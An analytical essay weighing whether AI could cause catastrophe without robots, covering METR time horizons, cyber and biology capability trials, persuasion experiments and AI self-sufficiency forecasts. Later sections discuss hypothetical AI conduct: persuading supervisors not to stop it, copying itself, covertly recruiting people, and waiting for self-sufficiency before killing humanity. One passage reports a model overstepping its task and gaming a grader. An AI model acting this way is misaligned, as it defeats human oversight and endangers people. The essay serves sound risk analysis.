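METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has the best-known measure of progress in digital work. It hires skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take, then has AI models try the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the AI can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

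To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results. For a task that takes a person time $t$, the estimated chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives an average $\beta$ of roughly 0.6 for its software tasks. Each doubling of a task's length then multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8.

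Raising a model's success rate from 50% to 80%, or odds of four to one, takes about $\ln 4 / 0.6 \approx 2.3$ halvings of the task's length. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is roughly what *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found. If the same curve held up to 99%, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% one. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about four minutes. This figure is only a rough guide, because METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure this properly. But it shows why it is unfair to compare a software horizon at 50% with a household robot that people expect to work almost every time.

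In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists METR's horizon estimates for successive models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, about 180 times GPT-4's horizon less than three years earlier. The uncertainty is large, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

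Estimates of the pace have varied too. Kwa and colleagues found the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set. The larger set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

An outside check of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

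Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether each doubling of an AI's time horizon represents the same amount of progress. He analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily after that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If he's right, METR's chart overstates the progress from GPT-4 to o1 and understates the progress since then.

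A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real ones. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are so contrived that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger people. He also criticises the sample of people who supplied the human times as small and biased. He acknowledges that METR had already described many of the ways its tasks differ from real ones. A computer scores every task, few have penalties for mistakes, and none involves other agents who might cooperate or compete. The lack of opponents matters a great deal here, because an AI trying to escape human control would face people trying to stop it.

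METR's 2025 comparison across domains is the closest thing to a direct test of AI's software skills against its physical skills. METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, often using rough figures for how long the tasks take humans. Horizons for scientific questions, contest mathematics and programming were about 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate.

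The physical skill in the comparison was driving. METR used reports from Tesla owners with Full Self-Driving software, and counted it as a failure each time a driver had to take over. If failures come at a constant rate, averaging one every $k$ minutes, half of all drives lasting $k \ln 2$ minutes will have no failures. METR used that length as the 50% horizon, and found that Tesla's doubled about every 20 months. At that pace a horizon grows about 2.3-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold for one that doubles every four months.

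Anyone who used Tesla to judge AI's progress in software would have badly misjudged its pace. But Tesla may also be a poor guide to driving. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, although it lacked the data to put Waymo on the chart. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, years before any language model could manage a minute of programming. At 60 miles an hour, 2,000 miles would take about 33 hours, which gives a 50% horizon of about 23 hours. METR says it is unclear how to interpret Waymo's claim. A long drive also resembles many short tasks in a row, which METR doesn't count as one long task when it measures software. The comparison still shows that AI doesn't always acquire physical skills last.

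Driving requires judgement about the physical world but not hands, since a computer can steer and brake directly. By January 2026 there were driverless cars and trucks on public roads, and Narayanan considered driverless cars already much safer than human drivers. General-purpose robots, which have to grip things, are further behind, and the evidence about them is less systematic. It consists largely of isolated reports from 2025, such as the robots that unpacked groceries and Brooks's low opinion of robot hands. METR also collected scores from RLBench, a benchmark of robot manipulation, using the length of the benchmark's demonstrations as the human completion times, but it still wanted success rates for the individual tasks.

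| Skill | Date | Result | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | February 2026 | 50% horizon of about 12 hours (Lee) | Interval of 5 to 66 hours; tidy tasks |
| Operating a computer by sight | March 2025 | Horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than software, with similar growth (METR) | Few benchmarks |
| Driving a Tesla | 2025 | Horizon doubles about every 20 months (METR) | Reports from owners; Waymo missing |
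| Unpacking groceries | 2025 | Success with little prior context | A demonstration, with no trend |
| Dexterity across many tasks | September 2025 | No robot hand had shown much, in Brooks's view | One expert's judgement |

### How much to infer from slow robots

Let $G$ mean that AI has the general intelligence that a catastrophe would require, and $R$ that robots are still clumsy. Bayes' rule gives the odds of $G$ after seeing $R$:

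$$\frac{P(G \mid R)}{P(\neg G \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid G)}{P(R \mid \neg G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}.$$

Clumsy robots are strong evidence against $G$ only if they would be surprising if AI did have the intelligence. Suppose someone starts out thinking $G$ is 50% likely, and would expect clumsy robots 95% of the time if $G$ were false. If they think an intelligent enough AI would master robots quickly, they might expect clumsy robots only 20% of the time if $G$ were true. Seeing clumsy robots should then lower their estimate of $G$ from 50% to 17%. If they instead think poor robot hands and scarce data would hold back even a very intelligent AI, they might expect clumsy robots 85% of the time if $G$ were true, and their estimate should fall only to 47%.

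These numbers are illustrative, but something like the 85% seems much easier to defend. Robots are clumsy even when people steer them by remote control, so a robot can be clumsy without its controller lacking intelligence. A robot that learned new chores as quickly as a child would be strong evidence of a general ability to learn, but the absence of such a robot is much weaker evidence that AI lacks that ability.

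Robots' clumsiness is also a poor measure of how much AI has changed. General-purpose robots remained clumsy while time horizons rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

Once we can watch AI do digital work directly, we learn little more about its digital abilities from robots. A robot's failures in a kitchen are still evidence about whether AI could carry out plans that require it to predict or handle physical objects itself.

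So slow progress in robotics should make someone who knows nothing else about AI slightly more skeptical, perhaps by a few percentage points. Someone who has already seen how AI performs on long digital tasks should hardly change their view at all.

### Failures in digital work

Skeptics can find better evidence of AI's limits in tests of models than in robots' trouble with dishwashers. In November 2026 METR published a new set of tests, some of them much longer and more open-ended than its old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the capabilities as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two failures. When METR asked models to design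 new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Neither task involves a body, so robot hands can't explain the failures. Both require judgement about quality where no automatic check exists, and an AI pursuing a long plan against human opponents would need a good deal of judgement. If these failures persist as models improve, they will be much better evidence than clumsy robots for the skeptic's claim that AI lacks some general ability.

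AI companies' records of their own work also support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 35% for launching the training and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a long time to correct.

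In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures like these to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates an 80% horizon on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of this gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well can be much faster. Naam says people had estimated this effect at up to tenfold, which would leave a three- or fourfold gap to explain. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

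This is a serious argument for longer timelines that doesn't depend on robotics. It doesn't show that progress has stalled, though, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. AI has also been useful for building better AI despite its weak judgement. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of AI capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. He adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to greater spending and other inputs.

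The strongest evidence for the skeptic would be AI failing at digital tasks that combine the demands of a dangerous plan but don't involve a robot. These tasks would be long and unfamiliar, with opponents who adapt and no quick way to check progress. If several generations of models kept failing at them, even with plenty of time and computing power, it would be reasonable to think that a catastrophe requiring such a plan was some way off. Those failures would be less reassuring about catastrophes in which people supply the judgement.

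Poor judgement can itself be a hazard. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its users want. He also finds that it often goes beyond its task and is good at pleasing an automatic grader in ways that may not match the user's intent. An AI that is very good at solving problems but bad at understanding what people want could do a lot of damage unintentionally, even though a skeptic could cite the same failings as evidence that AI still lacks common sense.

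## What catastrophes could AI cause without a body?

Many researchers who worry about AI argue that an AI could be dangerous without most human skills. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AIs "only need a few specific capabilities to cause catastrophe", in response to readers who see no cause for concern while AI can't drive cars or fold clothes. An AI that could hack computer systems or create bioweapons would be a serious threat even if it couldn't iron a shirt.

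A similar reply appears in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an undated page from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The page sympathizes with Rodney Brooks and other roboticists over newspaper pictures of robots with glowing red eyes, and says the real concern is intelligence whose goals conflict with ours. Such an intelligence, if superhuman, would need "merely an internet connection" to cause trouble. It could pay people or manipulate them into doing any physical tasks it needed done, without telling them why.

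Yann LeCun could accept the institute's argument without changing his position, because it is about superhuman AI, which he thinks is years away. Hendrycks and colleagues are harder for him to answer, since they claim that a few narrow skills would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) assumes even less capability in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, where he argues that AI can do great harm without beating human experts at anything, because it is cheap. A criminal who wants to write a convincing scam message to one particular person has to spend hours or days researching them. An AI could do the same for everyone in a city without feeling guilty.

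There is a gap in the argument from a few capabilities, though. "Hack computer systems" describes something software can do alone. "Create bioweapons" includes laboratory work, and an AI with no body can contribute only the part that consists of information. To see what the objection has to establish, think of each route to catastrophe as a list of ingredients, and let $T_{ij}$ be the date when ingredient $j$ of route $i$ becomes available. A route opens when its last ingredient arrives, and the danger begins when the first route opens:

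$$D = \min_i \max_j T_{ij}.$$

Robots set a lower limit on $D$ only if every route to catastrophe includes them. A single route without robots removes that limit, but the route has to be complete, with somebody or something doing all the remaining work. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, observe that many people respond to warnings of extinction by asking "But how?" It is reasonable to ask this about smaller catastrophes too.

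Four routes come up most often:

| Route | What the AI contributes | Physical work left over | Who or what could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on essential services | Finding flaws, moving through networks, giving damaging commands | Opening valves, cutting power | Equipment the victims already own |
| Biological weapons | Designs, instructions, troubleshooting | Getting materials, laboratory work, release | Terrorists, or contractors who don't know the purpose |
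| Persuasion and recruitment | Conversation, planning, payment | Whatever the plan requires | The recruits |
| Automated AI research | Ideas, code, experiments on computers | Making chips, supplying power, running data centres | The people who do these jobs now |

### Attacks on essential services

The lack of robots matters least for cyberattacks on infrastructure, because computers already open valves at water plants and operate switches on power grids. An attacker who controls those computers can do physical harm with the equipment already in place.

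AI became much better at breaking into networks during 2026. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. In April, Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

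The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the same model finished in six of ten attempts. The jump from three to six could be partly luck, since a model that really succeeded half the time would manage three or fewer successes in about one in six sets of ten attempts. But the newer version was also the first model to solve a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the sort of computer that runs physical machinery. The version tested in April had failed at it, but had got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so its failure was no evidence about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

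These results bear on LeCun's worry that small errors build up over a long plan. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one mistake ended the attack, finishing 30% of the time would take a success rate per step of

$$0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.96,$$

and finishing 60% of the time would take about 0.98. Either the model makes very few mistakes or it recovers from them. Recovery is the likelier explanation, because a computer usually reports at once that a command has failed, and the attacker can try another. Errors compound much faster in a plan that nobody can correct along the way.

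The institute also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. These estimates depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and for most tasks the institute relied on experts' guesses of how long people take instead of timing them. It also capped how much text a model could process on each task, which understates what models can do with a higher limit. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, but that rating is the company's judgement of what its model could do and doesn't measure any damage.

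Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some skeptics think Anthropic exaggerated Mythos Preview's capabilities, and that they note GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of benchmarks. The complaint about Anthropic's publicity may be fair, but GPT-5.5's results are not reassuring, because they mean that two companies have the capability instead of one. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise describes today's cyber capabilities as following a long-standing trend. The institute's figures suggest faster progress than that, and even the Forum accepts that the models pose credible risks to critical infrastructure.

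This capability won't stay with a few companies either. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Even if a company limits how its best model can be used, people outside its control can expect to have similar abilities well within a year.

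The simulations were easier than real attacks because the model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but it can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A real operator would respond by cutting connections and changing passwords. Defenders can also use AI to find the same flaws first and fix them.

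Getting into a system is also not enough to cause a catastrophe. A few hours without power is a nuisance for most people, but several weeks without power or clean water across a whole country could kill a great many. To cause an outage that long and widespread, an attacker would have to hit many different systems at once, and either keep them down despite their operators' efforts or damage equipment that takes months to replace. None of the institute's tests covers this. It is the step where an attack is most likely to fail, and better robots would do almost nothing to change that. Repairs take engineers and spare parts, so a shortage of physical labor would hurt the defenders more than the attacker.

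### Help with biological weapons

In March 1995 five members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a poisonous liquid on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that 13 people died and 5,800 suffered serious injuries, and that the cult's aim was to bring about the end of the world. The cult fell short because its weapon could not cause destruction on that scale. Robots would not have brought it noticeably closer to its aim, since it already had the motive and people willing to carry the poison onto the trains.

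A contagious disease needs much less physical work per victim, because infected people carry it to others. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. A handful of people could in principle start an outbreak of that size if they had the right knowledge, materials, a laboratory and enough practical skill to succeed.

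AI has become strong at the part of developing chemical and biological weapons that involves only information. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-discovery system to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within six hours it proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, though a list of candidates is still far from a usable weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. It also covers a benchmark in which every AI agent tested beat the median human expert on three kinds of digital task, including programming automated laboratory equipment.

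The best evidence about the physical part comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters for dangerous topics switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, without a protocol, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

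The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The main result therefore shows no sign that AI helped.

Participants with AI made somewhat more partial progress. They succeeded at growing cells 68.8% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the others, and did so about six days sooner. They also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

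This was much less help than most people had expected. The researchers had planned for 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the other group to complete the core tasks, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants struggled most when they needed accurate technical details from the AI, because the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Much of the work depends on tacit knowledge that people pick up by watching and practising, such as what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile, and video conveys this better than text.

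The trial therefore counts against a 2023 claim by Hendrycks and colleagues. They cited an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argued that AI could increase the number of people with the required skills by orders of magnitude, and so increase the risk. An increase of 1.4 times, or even 2.62 times, is much smaller than that.

The trial is weaker evidence about late 2026. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have failed to detect it nearly two times in three. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed the AI a picture of their work. In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the process into separate tasks, and simplified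 some of them. Hong and colleagues say their result isn't a suitable estimate of the worst case.

In the comparison group, five of 76 beginners completed all three core tasks with only the internet for help and at most 156 hours in the laboratory. More than nine in ten failed, so practical skill is a real obstacle. But a determined group doesn't need most of its members to succeed, and it can take longer than the study's eight weeks or look for someone who already has the training.

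Practical skill is still the biggest obstacle measured on this route, and there are probably others in the stages that the trial left out. The trial also included no trained scientists, and AI may help them more than it helps beginners because they can tell when its advice is wrong.

### Persuading and recruiting people

An AI without a body can try to persuade people to do physical tasks for it. That makes persuasion useful on almost every other route to catastrophe. Persuasion could also contribute directly to a loss of control, if an AI talked its supervisors out of stopping it.

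AI is now very good at changing minds in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that argued for it. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament with over a thousand entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

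On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated to politics did. The AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Another eight hours of coaching, in which debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

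The AI's advantage appears to come from speed and volume. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation best predicted persuasion, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. This resembles Carlini's point about efficiency. An AI that can give people far more reasons in the same conversation doesn't have to understand them more deeply than a champion debater does.

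Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could get people to act. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. After chatting with the AI, they gave 21.3 pence more than people who had talked about something else, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence.

None of these experiments measured whether an AI could persuade people to help with something dangerous or illegal, which is very different from giving part of an unexpected pound to a famous charity. The effects also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants had signed up for paid online studies and spent around 15 minutes in conversation. An AI that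 approached people outside a study would first have to get their attention, and they may trust a friend more than a stranger, however fluent.

Recruitment has a further difficulty that political persuasion doesn't, which is that a failed attempt can expose the plot. Suppose each person an AI approaches has a probability $r$ of reporting it. The chance that it can approach $n$ people without anyone doing so is

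$$(1-r)^n.$$

If $r$ is 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 approaches and under 1% after 500. Being able to hold thousands of conversations at once is therefore a great advantage to someone promoting a political opinion, but much less useful to someone who needs secrecy.

An AI could avoid most suspicion from the people it recruits by hiding the purpose of their work. People accept paid work from strangers online every day, and a request to collect a parcel gives nobody a reason to call the police. The Future of Life Institute describes such people as doing an AI's bidding "unwittingly". But some jobs look suspicious even when split into smaller tasks, and the skilled people who do them are the most likely to notice. The hardest step for the AI is finding people who can do the dangerous work and are either willing or unaware. Persuasion is easiest to use for harm when recruits can be kept unaware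 of the purpose or when the harmful act is ordinary, such as approving a request or sharing a password.

### Automating AI research

Unlike the other routes, AI research harms nobody directly. But AI could speed up the development of better AI, which would then develop the skills needed for the other routes sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Most of the work is reading, writing code and running experiments on computers. It still depends on chips and electricity, but people already produce both for commercial reasons, and researchers can improve software with the chips they have.

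The measurements come mainly from companies that sell AI. Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's success rates on research tasks or the recent acceleration in Anthropic's capability index, and both companies gain from looking advanced.

It would also be a mistake to read OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks as the share of its research that AI does. The figure leaves out the work that nobody can package as a task, such as deciding what to study. That work limits how much automation can achieve. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast as people and people do the rest at their old pace, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

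$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If AI did half the work of research instantly, research would go at most twice as fast. If it did 90%, research could go up to ten times as fast. The speedup therefore depends heavily on the work that is hardest to automate. At present this seems to be research judgement, which was the weakness METR found when it asked models to design new tests. Computing power is another limit, since testing a good idea still means waiting to run an expensive experiment.

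Advances in AI's judgement and computing power depend little on better robot hands. AI research may speed up robotics more than robotics speeds up AI. Someone who expects useful household robots in ten years usually assumes that people will do the research at about today's pace. If AI took over much of the programming and simulation, the robots could arrive sooner, although engineers would still have to build hands and wear them out in testing. Anyone who cites slow robotics as a reason to doubt that AI could soon become catastrophic therefore also needs a forecast of AI research, which progress in robotics can't provide.

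### Robots and skilled hands

A plan might fail because there are no robots to carry it out, or because the plotters have nobody skilled enough to do it by hand. The laboratory trial is evidence only of the second obstacle. Its participants worked by hand and didn't need robots, and those who failed lacked training. Skeptics could still cite the trial as evidence of either obstacle, because both are in the physical world and easy to confuse.

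The shortage of dexterous robots and the shortage of people with laboratory skills can end at different times. A robot that clears tables well would be of little use in a virology laboratory, and its arrival would be little evidence of when terrorists could make a pathogen. Laboratory skills could become easier to obtain without any progress in household robots. An AI that watched through a camera and corrected someone's technique could teach some of what beginners currently learn from YouTube. A group could also recruit a trained biologist or pay a commercial laboratory. Specialised laboratory machines, which need none of the general dexterity that Brooks writes about, already do some steps without human hands.

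One premise of the argument that a catastrophe requires robots is that neither people nor existing machines would do enough of the physical work. This is more plausible when there is more work to do. A cyberattack on a water plant could require almost none, and a pathogen requires skilled work from a small team. Conquering a country by force requires a very large number of soldiers or robots, so the premise is much more convincing there. In the first two cases, any physical bottleneck would depend on how many people have the skill and the motive, and how closely others are watching the laboratories and suppliers they would need.

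Skeptics can still argue, without appealing to robotics, that practical skill is scarce and slow to acquire, and that AI hasn't made much difference to it so far. That is correct on the evidence from 2025. But this argument gives no reason to think the danger is decades away, because people's lack of skill could become less of a barrier as soon as AI becomes a better teacher.

### How far the digital routes reach

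No published test has measured harm on a scale close to catastrophic, and for obvious reasons none will. The British tests used simulated networks, the laboratory tasks were stand-ins for dangerous ones, and only a pound was at stake in the donation experiment. These tests provide evidence about particular skills. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI can have serious physical effects without a robotic body, but warn that evidence for one step in a path to catastrophe "does not automatically support the entire pathway".

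Their warning has some arithmetic behind it. If a plan has five stages and each has an even chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, the whole plan works about 3% of the time. Someone who finds each stage plausible can easily overestimate the chance of all five. But cheap digital labour also allows many attempts. With a 3% chance each time, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed with a probability of

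$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 0.78.$$

The chance of success would change from one attempt to the next. Defenders learn from failed attacks, as they did after earlier computer worms and terrorist plots, and arrests and repairs make the next attempt harder. If AI gives many more people the skills to attack, the danger will depend largely on whether defenders learn faster than attackers can try again. There is little evidence yet either way.

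The routes also lead to different catastrophes. Biological weapons are the clearest route to mass casualties, though cyberattacks could also kill many people if the disruption lasted long enough. Hacking, persuasion and AI research matter more for loss of control, since an AI without any robots could use them to copy itself to new computers, win over its supervisors and improve faster than they can follow.

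Extinction is much harder to cause in any of these ways. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, and some people might be able to adapt. Anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction has to explain why nobody could intervene and why nobody would recover. An AI that relied on computers and hired people to cause extinction would also be killing the workers who keep its power stations running.

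## Would an AI need robots to outlast humanity?

An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its own power supply, since nobody would be left to replace parts such as burnt-out transformers. This is the most convincing reason to think a catastrophe requires robots, because it applies however intelligent the AI is.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, developed the argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He wrote that losing a conflict with such an AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict, because AI depends on infrastructure that people maintain. People make and fit replacements when parts of the power grid break. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires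 one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with only a few key companies at each step, scattered around the world. Engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

An AI with long-term goals has to keep running to achieve them, so it would not kill everyone until something else could replace the people who keep it running. If only large numbers of capable robots could do that, and those robots are years away, then extinction is also years away.

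Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers drew a more hopeful conclusion in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They compare AI's dependence on people to our dependence on the plants that produce oxygen, and think a superintelligent AI would presumably want to preserve humanity. In their view, an AI might decide that people were superfluous if machines had taken over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and cable-laying, but automating all of this would take a long time, and each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. They also doubt that robotics will ever progress as fast as AI, because software benefits from ever-faster computers and anyone can copy it almost instantly.

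People depend on plants but still clear forests. Similarly, an AI that depended on people would have a reason to keep as many as it needed, which could be far fewer than are alive now. For example, if it needed 80 million workers, that would be about 1% of humanity. The total would be higher because those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, but the AI's dependence wouldn't protect everyone else.

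The checkpoints depend on people being willing to stop at them. Companies automate mines and chip factories to save money, and a company that holds back may lose business to competitors that don't, so people might go ahead with every step even if they saw it coming.

### What self-sufficiency would take

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a milestone that people can forecast for when AI could replace the human workers it depends on. An AI population, which includes the chips, power stations, factories and robots that sustain the AI systems, is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

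AIs would have to do a lot of work just to keep running. If they used hardware like today's, Cotra imagines swarms of robots maintaining the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. Growing would be harder. AIs could at first run more copies on the same chips by making their code more efficient, but those gains would run out. They would then need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over a longer period, they would have to find new raw materials, cope with pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

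This milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots while people still did the job because nobody had installed the robots. Cotra doubts this gap would last more than a couple of years. AI companies are keen on new technology and sell few tightly regulated products, and she expects them and their suppliers to race to automate their own work. She also expects a confusing period in which AIs do most of the research, many robots are at work, and nobody can tell how easily the remaining people could be replaced.

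An AI that wants to survive and understands what it needs would have to wait until it was self-sufficient before killing everyone. The date it reaches self-sufficiency is therefore the earliest that this one kind of catastrophe could happen. But the catastrophe could follow very soon after that date, so the reassurance comes almost entirely from how far off self-sufficiency is.

### Cotra and Lee on the date

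In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She later debated the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Lee gave such a population less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

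Lee bases his forecast on how slowly simple robots have spread. Six years earlier, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects this is because they needed too much maintenance for a business with thin margins, rather than because a breakthrough was missing. Similarly, he says Waymo has working driverless cars but will need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

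Cotra asked whether humanoid robots are of so little use because of their bodies or because of the AI controlling them. She leans towards the AI being the main problem. If it is, better AI would make existing robots useful almost at once, and factories already build thousands or tens of thousands of them a year. Lee thinks the bodies are bad too, especially the hands, which lack the touch sensors and fine control of human hands. People have trouble steering robots by remote control, which supports his view. But he also said that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. An AI that can rebuild its surroundings would therefore need good hands less than one that has to work in an ordinary kitchen.

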